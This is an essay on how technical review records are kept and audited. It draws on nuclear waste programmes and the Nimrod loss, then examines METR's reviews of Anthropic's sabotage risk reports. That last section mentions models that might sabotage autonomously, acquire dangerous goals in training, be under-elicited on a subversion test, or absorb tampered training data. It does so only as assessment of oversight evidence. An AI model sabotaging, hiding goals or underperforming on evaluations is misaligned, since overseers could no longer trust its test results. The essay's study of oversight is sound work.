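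"Clarification" is probably the category most open to abuse. An author might change "The model did not break into a network during testing" to "The model cannot break into a network" and argue that the new sentence is simply clearer. But this edit turns a test result into a claim about everything the model could do, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to release it. An AI developer that adopted these classes should treat any change to a result, a claim or its scope as major, however few words it involves.

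CBFO allows no more than five interim changes before a document must be completely revised. Minor changes don't count towards this limit. Each interim change may be harmless on its own, but together they can produce a document that nobody has read as a whole. After a complete revision, the document goes back to the original team by default under MP 4.2.

Every change also alters the revision number. Revision 2 becomes 2.1 after a minor or interim change, and 3 after a major change or when the office incorporates several interim changes together. A reader who sees "Revision 2.4" can't tell whether the four changes fixed typos or altered a process. The preparer should therefore identify all the changes, either by marking additions and deletions in the text or by summarising them in a memo or email. Marked text is the better record, because a summary includes only the changes its author remembers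 and thinks worth mentioning.

### The 1996 review of the shaft seals

The operators of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant will have to seal its four shafts to the surface when the plant closes. In 1996, Sandia National Laboratories was designing the seals for the plant's application to the Environmental Protection Agency. The design filled each shaft with columns and plugs of concrete, clay, asphalt, compacted salt and earth. *Final WIPP Shaft Seal System Design Review* (Stinebaugh, 1996) collects the papers from the second of two reviews of the design. Stinebaugh, who worked for Sandia, chaired the panel. The other members were Malcolm Gray of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited and two consultants, John Tinucci and Stephen Phillips.

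The same four people had reviewed the preliminary design earlier that year and had accepted some of the responses only on condition that the detailed design include the promised changes. Gray had attached conditions to his acceptance of every response. The second review began with a package of documents on 1 April and ended with a meeting in Albuquerque from 24 to 26 April. Because the panel hadn't changed, the people who had set the conditions could check whether the designers had met them.

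On 25 April, Gray wrote that he had reappraised his comments of 7 March. He withdrew all his conditions and accepted the responses to his comments MG-1 to MG-25. He attributed this change to what Sandia's staff and contractors told him at the meeting, where they gave presentations and then answered questions in small groups. Many of his concerns had been about whether anyone could build the seals, and the amount and rigour of the work on this question impressed him. Stinebaugh also thought the presentations mainly showed the reviewers how much work had gone into the design.

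That is a good reason to change one's mind, but an outsider will find it hard to check because Gray's letter doesn't discuss the 25 comments individually or show which information settled each one.

Gray also listed seven remarks on matters that were still open:

- Someone would have to demonstrate the building methods that went beyond existing practice.
- He couldn't see clearly which design criteria had led to the choice of materials.
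- The documents didn't discuss conflicting evidence about when gas can break through a clay seal.
- They didn't discuss in detail how the materials would last, for example over 10,000 years.
- He wasn't confident that he understood how much water would flow in and around the seals.
- The designers had studied the mechanical behaviour of the rock damaged by digging the shafts, but its effect on water flow was less clear.
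- Heat from the sealing materials could change the flow of water through the rock, so he wanted the designers to reconsider those materials and present alternatives.

He didn't insist on a solution to all of these. Experts around the world considered many of them unresolved, and some might be impossible to resolve. In such cases, he would accept documents that acknowledged the concern and described how the design limited the effects of the uncertainty. A reviewer of an AI report who doubts that any existing test can rule out a dangerous capability could reasonably ask for the same.

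On the damaged rock, the designers promised to raise and discuss the issues "to demonstrate awareness", without resolving them all, and the form shows that Gray accepted this. On heat, they kept the design and promised to acknowledge his concern in the text. The review plan allowed such answers because it defined "comment resolution" as agreement on how to address a comment as the design progressed. This helps explain how the panel and the designers could settle more than 30 comments on 26 April between mid-morning and about two in the afternoon.

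The forms for the last two remarks are numbered MG-6 and MG-7, although the earlier series already ran from MG-1 to MG-25. A later reader who sees "MG-6" therefore has to work out which of two comments it refers to. Including the review round or document revision in each number would have prevented this.

Phillips's comments show how one reviewer's objection can affect an answer given to another. The design included *waterstops*, rings of asphalt cut into the salt around the shaft to block water. Phillips asked whether the estimated two years for the surrounding salt to heal allowed for the gap that the asphalt would leave as it cooled and shrank. The designers replied that the estimate did not explicitly allow for the gap, but that the salt would soon creep inwards and close it, especially once the salt had warmed up. Their answer to Phillips therefore relied partly on the heat that worried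 Gray. If they had switched to a cold material to satisfy Gray, Phillips's form would have described a design that no longer existed, and he would have needed to review the new one.

Some of the promises were also much easier to check than others. Phillips asked whether people could safely work below an electromagnet holding the tamper, a heavy weight used to compact the salt. The designers wrote out the sentence they would add, which said that workers would mechanically secure the tamper to the crane before anyone went under it, so anyone can look for that sentence in the final report. When Tinucci asked for a clearer explanation of why the shafts needed such a complicated system, the designers replied that they would include one when they expanded their outline into a report, so a later reader has no particular passage to look for.

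In his memo of 27 April, Stinebaugh reported that the reviewers had accepted every response, either fully or conditionally. He called it "imperative" that the staff do what they had promised and give the reviewers evidence that they had done so.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Shaft Sealing System Compliance Submittal Design Report* (August 1996) has a section called "Longevity", about a page long in the main text, which corresponds to Gray's remark about how the materials would last. The designers kept the clay blocks, although Gray had raised a concern about the joints between them and both he and Phillips had suggested compacting the clay in the shaft instead. The designers had told Phillips that nobody had yet shown compaction would make the clay dense enough. They also kept the heated asphalt. To match these passages to the comments, a reader has to build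 a crosswalk by hand.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Title 40 CFR Part 191 Subparts B and C Compliance Recertification Application* (2004) describes the last step, in which the staff sent each reviewer the text changes that dealt with his conditionally accepted comments, and he confirmed by letter that he fully accepted them. The application also quotes Gray's overall verdict that the design would probably meet the requirements "when completed as stated immediately above". But the excerpt begins with that sentence, so someone who had only the application couldn't tell that the condition was Gray's request that the documents acknowledge the unresolved concerns.

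### Reading the whole document or only the changes

A full re-review is better for finding sentences that have become false without being edited, such as the one about daily checks in section 6. But it is slow, and people read less carefully the second time, especially the parts they remember as being fine. Some will object to passages they accepted before, and these objections may be correct, but they can keep a document in review for a long time. Reviewers can also miss deletions, because a clean copy of draft 5 doesn't show that section 5.2 once contained a comparison with a human analyst.

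Reviewing only the differences is faster and directs attention to the text that nobody has checked yet. If every change is marked, the reviewer will see the deleted comparison struck through, but she won't see section 6, because nothing in it has changed. She may also miss a promised change that was never made, since an omission leaves no mark. If Sandia's designers had forgotten to write about longevity, a marked-up copy would not have shown the omission, but a crosswalk would have had an empty cell beside Gray's remark.

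The authors should mark changes against the version that each reviewer last accepted, even if this means preparing several files. If a reviewer last accepted draft 3, a file showing only the changes from draft 4 to draft 5 will omit the changes made between drafts 3 and 4.

The Department of Energy's procedures include no figures on how often a limited re-review missed an error, so it's hard to say how much a full one adds. A sensible compromise is to give each reviewer the marked changes and the crosswalk, and have at least one other person read the whole document before approval. Sandia seems to have done something similar. The final report credits Gray, Tinucci and Phillips with design reviews, and six people, including Stinebaugh, with reviews of the document itself.

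Authors can also search the text for every figure they have changed. In the invented case, a search for "95%" would have found the sentence in section 6, provided someone had realised that the success rate of 2 in 40 also appeared in the report as a failure rate. The search would have missed a sentence saying that the model "rarely succeeds", which probably only a person reading the whole document would notice.

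## How auditors test a review record

An auditor usually arrives after the reviewers have signed and the authors have moved on, so she works from the drafts, the comment forms and the published report. Even if she knows little about the subject, she can pick items from the record and trace each one through these documents to test whether the review took place as claimed.

### Tracing forwards and backwards

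A *forward trace* starts from a comment. The auditor finds the authors' response, looks for the promised change in the text, and checks that the reviewer accepted it. In the invented report on network intrusion, she might pick the comment about the 11 unfinished runs. The authors answered that they had repeated the runs, so she asks for the new logs. She then checks whether section 4.1 and the summary in draft 5 both give 5 of 40. Finally, she compares the dates, because a reviewer who signed on Monday can't have checked a correction made on Tuesday.

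This test finds unanswered comments, changes the authors promised but never made, and closures signed too early or by someone without authority to sign.

In a *backward trace*, the auditor compares the draft sent for review with the final version, picks a passage that changed, and looks for the comment or decision behind the change. Suppose draft 3 included the sentence "One of the people who wrote the tasks also scored the runs", but draft 5 doesn't, and no form records a request to delete it. A manager may have requested the deletion by telephone, or an author may have found the detail dull. Either way, readers no longer learn that the scoring wasn't independent, and the reviewers may have signed without noticing the deletion.

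The auditor could not have found this deletion by tracing forward, because there was no comment to start from. By tracing backward, auditors find edits made after the reviewers signed, edits that go further than a reviewer requested, and comments that the authors received but no one recorded.

Neither test finds a comment that was left out of the record and didn't change the text. To find one, the auditor needs evidence from outside the record, such as the reviewers' own copies of what they sent. She can also check that every designated reviewer returned a form, including those with no comments. Consecutive numbering helps too, because someone has to explain any missing number.

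### How many comments to check

Tracing one comment properly can take an hour, so for a long review the auditor will probably check a random sample. If the auditor finds no problems in the sample, a larger sample is stronger evidence that the rest of the record is sound.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is defective, for example because the response doesn't match the text. If an auditor picks *n* records at random, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5% and *n* is 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if the defect rate were 5% or more, the auditor would see 59 clean records in a row less than one time in 20. In that sense, 59 clean records support, at 95% confidence, a defect rate below 5%. With 58 records the probability is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. To support a rate below 1% at the same confidence, the auditor would need 299 clean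 records.

If the auditor finds one defect among the 59, the sample no longer supports the claim. It rules out only defect rates above about 8%, and the auditor should find out what went wrong before deciding how many more to check.

The formula works for a large archive, where taking out a few records hardly changes what remains. In a single review with 120 comments, each comment she checks leaves noticeably fewer unchecked, so a smaller sample will do. If six of the 120 are defective (5%), the probability that a sample of *n* misses all six is the number of ways to choose *n* comments from the 114 sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 120:

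C(114, *n*) / C(120, *n*)

This is 5.1% for 46 comments and 4.7% for 47, so 47 clean comments are enough. The same calculation for other numbers of defects gives the table below.

| Defective comments among the 120 | Comments to check for at least a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 12 | 26 |
| 6 | 47 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 1 | 114 |

Because of the last row, the auditor shouldn't rely on sampling for serious comments. A sample of 47 leaves out any particular comment with probability 73/120, or 61%. If the authors wrongly closed the one comment that could have stopped a release, she will probably miss it, and a low defect rate among the other comments doesn't make that error less serious. If 12 of the 120 comments are mandatory, she should trace all 12, plus 42 of the remaining 108 to rule out a 5% defect rate among those, for a total of 54.

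All of this assumes that the auditor draws the sample herself from a complete list. She also has to decide beforehand what counts as a defect. If a missing date and a false response both count, the defect rate means very little.

### The missing check copy at Yucca Mountain

In 1994, auditors examined the design documents for a tunnel at Yucca Mountain. The contractor, TRW Environmental Safety Systems, required a *checker*, an engineer who examines someone else's design, to write all comments on a *check copy* of the document. The auditors asked for the check copy of an analysis of supports for electrical cables. TRW's staff didn't have it, and said they could discard it because it wasn't a quality assurance record. Spence (1995), the director of the project's quality assurance division, enclosed the auditors' findings and the contractor's replies with *Evaluation of Amended Response to Corrective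 Action Request (CAR) YM-94-065*.

TRW investigated and found that six check copies were missing, none of them for designs in the class that needed full quality assurance. The copies were federal records, which staff may not throw away, but staff had relied on TRW's own procedure, which said that a check copy was not a quality assurance record. The checker's comments were lost with the copies, so no auditor could trace the comments forwards.

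For the structural designs, the auditors found no evidence of some of the checks. TRW intended to rely on the review summaries alone, but a signature on a summary shows only that the checker was satisfied, not what the checker examined. The check of the tunnel's steel supports, for example, was limited. The checker had received the analysis in pieces over a week, at various stages of completion, and told the auditors that nobody had made sure the results were reasonable given the inputs.

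Roberta Stambaugh of TRW then traced the surviving comments forwards. On one drawing, a checker had noticed that a reference number ending in 00004 should have ended in 00005. The wrong number remained in revision 00, and TRW committed to correcting it in revision 01. The error was small, but anyone who followed the reference would have opened the wrong analysis. Another document, a specification, had been through four rounds of review. She couldn't find the check copies for the first three, so she relied on the summaries, where the checker had indicated satisfaction.

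Stambaugh reported in December 1994 that the authors had dealt with most comments adequately. In a few cases she couldn't tell, because the documents had changed so much that individual comments were nearly impossible to follow. A crosswalk linking comments to changes would have helped. She also wrote that no records for the quality-affecting documents had been lost, although in September she had listed missing check copies for two specifications in that class. The copies may have turned up later, or she may have been counting only the finished documents.

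Some comments had ended in promises to make changes later. For example, the designers had agreed to add a note to four drawings that managers had already approved, the next time someone revised them. TRW kept a list of these promises with a name and an expected date for each, some as late as mid-1995, and Stambaugh asked her colleagues to report any she had missed. An auditor who traced one of these comments in January 1995 would have found a signed acceptance and an unchanged drawing, and would also have needed the list to judge how the comment had been handled.

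TRW also attributed many of the later discrepancies to the order of the work. Checkers had examined the designs before a large review at the 90% stage, and designers then made changes in response to that review that introduced discrepancies. Spence accepted a plan to do the checking after the review.

### Corrections without initials

Two years later, another auditor, Mario Diaz, examined the records that Sandia National Laboratories kept of its work for Yucca Mountain. The project's rules required anyone authorised to correct a record to initial or sign the correction and date it. Sandia's own procedure also required them to draw a single line through the error, so that the old entry stayed legible, and write the right information beside it. Diaz found several corrections with no initials or date. Sandia's records staff had accepted them using a form with a box for the statement "All corrections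 are reviewed and determined intentional". In *Verification of Corrective Actions and Closure of Deficiency Report*, Horton (1997) declared the matter closed in May 1997, nine months after Diaz had raised it.

Sandia first replied that the problem seemed limited, since nobody had ever sent its records back for correction. The audit team rejected this. The records centre that received the documents checked only that someone had authenticated them, that they included a table of contents, and that the page count was right, so its acceptance was no evidence about the corrections. Sandia then agreed to examine 20 more records "selected at random".

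Even if all 20 had been clean, they would have shown only that the defect rate was probably below 14%. They also don't seem to have been a random sample of the archive. The lists attached to Sandia's results are two batches of records it had sent to the centre, and those batches contain the three numbered examples Diaz had given, so the auditor apparently got a closer look at the batches he already knew about.

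The defects in the 20 were trivial. Peggy Warner, Sandia's records manager, found that her staff had been adding page counts, project numbers and quality assurance designations to first pages so that the central index would accept the documents. She concluded that the content was unaffected and that it wasn't worth collecting initials and dates. That seems right for page counts, but the box on the form would also have covered a changed measurement, and a later reader couldn't have told the two kinds of change apart. Sandia removed the box and revised its procedure so that records staff could make purely administrative changes themselves.

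### Comments settled before the formal review

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. In 2006 the Department of Energy asked permission to reduce the amount of magnesium oxide, which takes up carbon dioxide, from 1.67 to 1.2 times the amount of carbon in the repository. The EPA thought that one of the supporting reports, by Sandia, looked rushed and raised important issues without resolving them. Yet the technical reviewer had returned the comment form with no comments.

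Two inspectors visited Carlsbad on 27 and 28 November 2007 to find out how this could happen. Juan Reyes, who ran the agency's radiation protection division, sent their report, dated February 2008, to the department. By then, a contractor had looked into the blank form. The reviewer had made technical comments, but he and the authors had settled them all during a long informal review. He had nothing left to write when the formal review began, so the blank form was accurate but completely misleading about what had happened.

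The inspectors learned that this was normal. The Carlsbad office used its formal procedure, MP 4.2, mainly for high-level reports that it considered its own products. It reviewed many of the laboratories' other documents informally, and its staff exchanged comments by email without archiving them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, whether anyone kept a record of an informal review seemed to depend on the reviewer. The inspectors doubted all three organisations' claims that deadlines didn't affect their reviews.

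They wanted to keep informal review, which they thought might produce the most constructive criticism. They advised carrying over into the formal review any informal comments, analyses or checks that had affected the final product, at least in summary, in a way that "still fosters freedom of comment". A summary is weaker evidence than the original emails because someone writes it after the argument is over and may leave out the embarrassing parts. But reviewers who had to log every remark would probably make their frankest ones off the record. The EPA's compromise still gives an auditor a record to trace a change back to.

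Reviewers also often left no record when they recalculated a result and found it correct, so the next reader couldn't tell whether anyone had checked it. The reviewers in Carlsbad usually assumed that the laboratories had verified the calculations. Reyes and his inspectors suggested that reviewers note what they had checked and attach their own calculations.

The Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, a research centre that worked for the NRC, required reviewers assigned to check calculations to state which ones they had checked and how (Brient, 2004, *QAP-002 Review of CNWRA Documents, Reports, and Papers*). For an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be "I rescored 10 of the 40 runs by hand and got the same results". This takes a minute to write, and a later reader learns far more from it than from an empty form.

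### Which records programmes keep, and for how long

An auditor can trace only what someone has kept. No programme keeps everything, and the two waste programmes whose rules are easiest to compare differed slightly on what to keep.

In 1996, Sandia divided its quality assurance records for Yucca Mountain into two classes. *Lifetime* records include evidence about the quality of items important to the project, the quality of site data, and the training of the people who did the work. *Nonpermanent* records show only that staff followed the quality programme. Sandia classed comment forms from technical reviews of its published reports as lifetime records, along with the papers from any formal dispute over quality assurance. Completed forms for mandatory comments on work agreements (internal plans for a piece of work) were nonpermanent. If a package contained one lifetime record, Sandia treated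 the whole package as lifetime.

The procedures define these classes but don't say how many years records in either must be kept, so a reader couldn't have learned from them whether a nonpermanent comment form would still exist in 2010. An AI developer, whose legal duties to keep records come from other sources, could borrow the two classes but should add dates.

Sandia didn't have to keep discretionary comments, which it defined as those that an author could settle with an editorial or minor change, or that the reviewer chose to call discretionary. This saves a lot of paper, but if an author persuades a reviewer that her objection is only a suggestion, Sandia no longer has to keep it.

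The Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses kept the reviewed documents, the instructions to each reviewer, the comment and response forms, and the reports of any peer reviews with the authors' responses. In editorial reviews, editors marked up a copy and the author decided which changes to accept, but the centre did not keep the results as permanent records. Few people will ever need a record of punctuation changes, but an editor can also change a meaning by accident. An auditor who compared the versions would then find the new wording but no explanation for it. Storage is now cheap enough that keeping the editor's file is probably easier than deciding whether to delete it.

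The centre's parent organisation, the Geosciences and Engineering Division, later set a rule for outside comments. Its *QAP-002 Review of Documents, Reports, and Papers* (2007) requires staff to keep comments from clients and other outside reviewers, in whatever form they arrive, along with their resolution. An emailed objection therefore goes into the file with the official forms. In Carlsbad, the EPA's own emailed comments did not always reach the quality assurance staff, so after the inspection the agency decided to follow every such email with a letter.

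Sandia also required staff to store finished records in a container that could withstand a fire for at least an hour, until the project's records centre received them. If a record disappeared and nobody could recreate it, staff had to file a deficiency report on how the loss affected past and future work, so an auditor who found the report would at least know that a record was missing.

### Logs, hashes and signatures

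Sandia's practice of crossing out an error with a single line lets a reader see both the old entry and the new one. Software can protect an electronic record in a similar way, provided that the people who rely on it understand what it protects against.

In an *append-only log*, users can add entries but can't change or remove earlier ones. To correct an entry, a user adds a new one that refers to it. An administrator may be able to get around this restriction, so its reliability depends on how well the system is controlled.

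A *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, makes such tampering visible. The widely used SHA-256 method gives 64 characters for a file of any length. If someone changes "5 of 40" to "6 of 40" in draft 5, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the original hash. The reviewer can write down the hash of the draft she approved and compare it with the archived file's hash years later to check that the file is the same.

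A log can also chain its entries together, by computing each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, entry *k*)

If someone alters entry 12 in a log of 120, the hash of entry 12 changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all 109 hashes in less than a second, and the log will look consistent again. So someone outside that person's control has to hold a copy of a recent hash. A developer could send the latest hash to its outside reviewer every Friday, which would reveal nothing about the comments. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, chains its history in much the same way and has the same weakness.

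A *digital signature* links a text to the person who signed it. The reviewer signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Her signature on draft 5 isn't valid for draft 6, so nobody can move her approval to a later version undetected.

These tools show whether someone has altered an entry after making it, not whether the entry was true. If the authors repeated only eight of the 11 runs and wrote that they had repeated them all, the hash will still match. The tools also don't reveal omissions, such as an objection that a reviewer made by telephone and nobody entered. A signature proves that someone used the reviewer's key, not that she read the draft. Someone could write the entire log on the evening before the audit, with invented dates, and the hash chain would still verify, but the auditor would find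 no weekly copies.

Auditors at Yucca Mountain and in Carlsbad found that staff had thrown comments away, settled them by email or failed to act on them. None of the findings involved a forged entry. An AI developer with little time would therefore do better to make sure first that comments enter the record, and to add cryptography later.

### Paper compliance and the loss of the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (also quoted in Business & Human Rights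 Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

The Nimrod safety case was supposed to identify the aircraft's hazards and assess each one. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of Haddon-Cave's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. QinetiQ signed it off. A wing commander signed for the ministry, and Haddon-Cave found that he too had failed to check carefully, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

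Safety specialists call this "paper safety", a phrase that Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* uses in discussing the lessons of the Nimrod inquiry. People who object to detailed review records expect them to produce more of it. They think staff will fill in forms to satisfy the auditor, managers will mistake a full folder for a safe system, and engineers will have less time to think about what could go wrong. The Sandia audit gives them some support, since it took nine months to settle a finding that turned out to be largely about initials beside page counts.

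The Nimrod case supports the argument for fewer forms less than it seems to. Anyone who looked up the status of the hazards could have seen that the folder wasn't in order. If 40% of the hazards were open, an adviser who asked to see the closing evidence for six picked at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding an open one (1 − 0.6^6). Finding H73 would not have depended on the sample, because auditors check serious hazards one by one and H73 involved a possible catastrophic fire. The signatories weren't in the habit of tracing entries, and reducing the number of forms would not have changed that.

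The surviving papers also helped Haddon-Cave's later inquiry, which studied many thousands of documents over about 20 months. Without them he could hardly have established how many hazards were open when the others signed. His report contained 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The defence secretary told MPs that the government's response included a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry manages airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

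Auditing a review record works only if auditors look at the substance of the review. An auditor who only counted signatures would have passed the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave also found that the safety case missed key dangers. Tracing listed hazards can show which ones nobody closed, but it can't reveal hazards missing from the list.

Auditors can also miss false entries, as a food safety example in the London Review of Books article shows. A butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of disease had a written plan for controlling hazards. It mentioned quality awards he didn't have and gave physically impossible cooling times for meat. The inspectors who read the plan noticed neither problem. An auditor could have checked the awards with a telephone call, but would have needed to know how fast meat cools to question the cooling times.

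## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three Anthropic documents. These reviews are the nearest thing in AI to the comment files at Yucca Mountain and Carlsbad. METR published its objections, the severity of each, and the dates of the main steps. In 2026 it also began to list the objections it had dropped. Anthropic responded mostly in a shared Slack channel, document comments and calls, and little of this is public.

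| | Pilot sabotage report | Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR sent a draft review | Date not given | 25 February | 14 April |
| Last version METR considered | 26 October | 3 March | 27 April |
| Date of the review | 28 October 2025 | 12 March | 8 May |
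| Minor and significant objections in the earlier and later versions of the review | 23, then 12 | 23, then 15 | 9, then 7 |
| Did METR list what it dropped? | No | Yes | Yes, with a reason for each |

The May review seems to be the latest. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists it among the organization's recent work. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that when Anthropic published its next company-wide risk report in August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but hadn't done so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because METR wrote that report, any review comments on it would have to come from someone else.

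### The pilot review

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot report on 20 August 2025. The report covered *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A few METR employees had already given informal feedback on earlier drafts as individuals, but METR doesn't say what they had objected to.

METR asked Anthropic to go through a checklist of assumptions, for example that the company knew of no capability it hadn't told METR about. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It had interviewed one by the time it finished the review. That employee's account didn't substantially conflict with the answers, which is mildly reassuring, but one interview can't establish much.

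In one checklist answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less informative to readers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Outsiders can therefore tell that a reviewer's question changed the report, but they can't compare the old and new wording because METR doesn't identify the revised parts and can't publish the checklist answers.

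Another exchange is easier to follow because METR's recommendation and the resulting text are both public. Anthropic had cut from the public version its reasons for ruling out a dramatic difference in capability between Claude Opus 4 and an earlier model, and METR recommended adding a summary of what was missing. In the final report, Anthropic says it gave METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate.

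Anthropic and METR exchanged versions of the two reports until 26 October. METR says in a footnote that an earlier version of its review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one has 9 and 3. It adds that some of the 12 published issues were new, so it dropped more than 11 of the original 23. If five were new, it dropped 16. METR published neither the earlier version nor a list of the dropped issues, so the exact number is unknown.

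### The internal review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review that Bowman and colleagues released with the pilot report. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* describes both reviews as independent. The internal team was independent at most in the narrow sense of the waste programme's QAP 6.2, which is probably weaker than what most readers take the word to mean.

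The two reviews were also not independent of each other, because METR received a draft of the team's review shortly after starting its own. The draft must have helped METR, since colleagues know where the evidence is weak. But if both reviews object to the same passage, a reader can't tell whether METR found the problem itself or learned of it from the team. In the waste programme, by contrast, reviewers saw each other's comments only after submitting their own.

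For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic again gave METR a draft of the team's review, which METR lists as nonpublic evidence. For the automated-research section, METR received an internal review in a confidential supplement and doesn't name the reviewers. METR doesn't indicate in either case which of the issues it raised the internal reviewers had also raised. A reader of METR's 2026 reviews therefore learns that Anthropic's staff commented on the reports, but not what they objected to or whether anyone acted on their objections.

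### How METR sorts its objections

METR calls each objection an *issue* and gives it a topic and a severity. The topic is either *analytical rigor*, which covers the strength of the reasoning, or *adequacy of information*, which covers whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly and whether it could easily gather more. The severities are as follows.

| Severity | METR's test | Example from the pilot review |
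|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion | Anthropic treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence at all. |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim or part of one, without affecting the key conclusion | Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the complexity of the actions that some kinds of sabotage would require. |
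| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion | None |

METR also rates each of the report's main claims on both topics and says whether it agrees with the claim. It can agree with a claim and still find the argument for it weak, much as a reviewer at the waste programme could accept one response and still withhold concurrence from the document.

In the pilot, a claim with a significant issue got the rating "non-critical", which sounds harmless. In 2026, METR renamed this rating "significant issue(s)", so a reader who sees it in a summary table knows what to look for in the text.

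None of these labels obliges Anthropic to act on a comment, since METR can't stop it from approving or publishing a report. Even "critical" would only record a serious disagreement. METR hasn't used that label in any of the three reviews, but that doesn't mean the reports' evidence was good enough, because an issue is critical only if it threatens the conclusion. If METR has its own reasons to believe the conclusion, a badly supported argument for it can pass without a critical issue, as clearly happened in the automated-research review.

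For the Opus 4.6 report, METR added the label "issue resolved by private correspondence" for points it dropped because Anthropic gave it information or reasoning that wasn't in the report. When this only persuaded METR to lower an issue from significant to minor, METR says so in the entry.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage review

Anthropic published its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. METR began its official review the next day. METR says it received a draft with proposed redactions, although a public version was already out.

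During the next two weeks, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. It sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and on 4 March METR submitted two reviews for Anthropic's publication check. The reviews appeared on 12 March, 29 days after METR started.

Two paired METR documents share the title *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One covers the text of 11 February, and the other covers the revised text of 3 March. The following totals come from counting the entries in both.

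| | Review of the 11 February text | Review of the 3 March text | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical issues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last column matches METR's numbers, and METR reprints all nine dropped entries in an appendix. An auditor can therefore check that nothing disappeared from the list without a record between the two versions, which nobody could do in the 2025 pilot.

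METR had only about a day to check the revised report, and METR doesn't say whether it reread the whole document or only the changed passages. A day is enough time to look up the passages behind two dozen objections, but probably not to search the rest of the report for sentences the revisions had made inaccurate.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement alone doesn't show whether the release decision was sound at the time.

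### Two of the dropped issues

One of the nine entries concerned a test called Subversion Strategy. In the February text, Anthropic wrote that the model was "clearly under-elicited" on this test, meaning that the testers hadn't got the model to perform as well as it could. Anthropic said it had little confidence in the results, and didn't report them. METR objected that Anthropic should report them anyway. Anthropic confirmed privately that the model's performance was low, and METR marked the issue as resolved by private correspondence.

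According to METR's footnote, Anthropic then added information to the 3 March text, and METR removed the entry completely. (METR writes in the footnote that it had earlier lowered the issue's severity, but in the entry that it had removed the issue. The order of events is still clear enough.) METR doesn't quote the new text, so an auditor would still have to find the passage on Subversion Strategy in the revised report and check that it now includes a result.

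A more serious issue, which METR rated significant, disappeared without an explanation. Anthropic had argued that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It treated *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main way such goals might arise. METR objected that they might also arise earlier, while the model learns from a large body of text or from example answers.

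METR dropped the issue in its March review. It raised its rating of the claim's analytical rigor from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient", and its view of the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR reprints the objection in the appendix but doesn't explain why it dropped it. It says in general that its updates respond to Anthropic's revisions, so the text presumably changed. Anthropic may have added an argument about the other stages of training, narrowed the claim, or deleted the disputed sentences. An added argument would be new evidence of safety, but deleting the sentences would only remove a bad argument.

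The same uncertainty affects several of the minor issues. For instance, METR had complained that Anthropic didn't explain why tampered training data "would struggle to compete" with a significant quantity of clean data. Anthropic could have resolved this by adding an explanation or deleting the claim.

METR also softened some objections that don't appear in the appendix. In February, it wrote that the changes in scale and training since Claude Opus 4.5 were "significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. In March, it changed this to "plausibly significant enough" and dropped a demand for experiments to show that such changes don't matter. METR does mention that it updated the text of a few issues that Anthropic had partly resolved, but readers have to compare the two reviews line by line to find out which.

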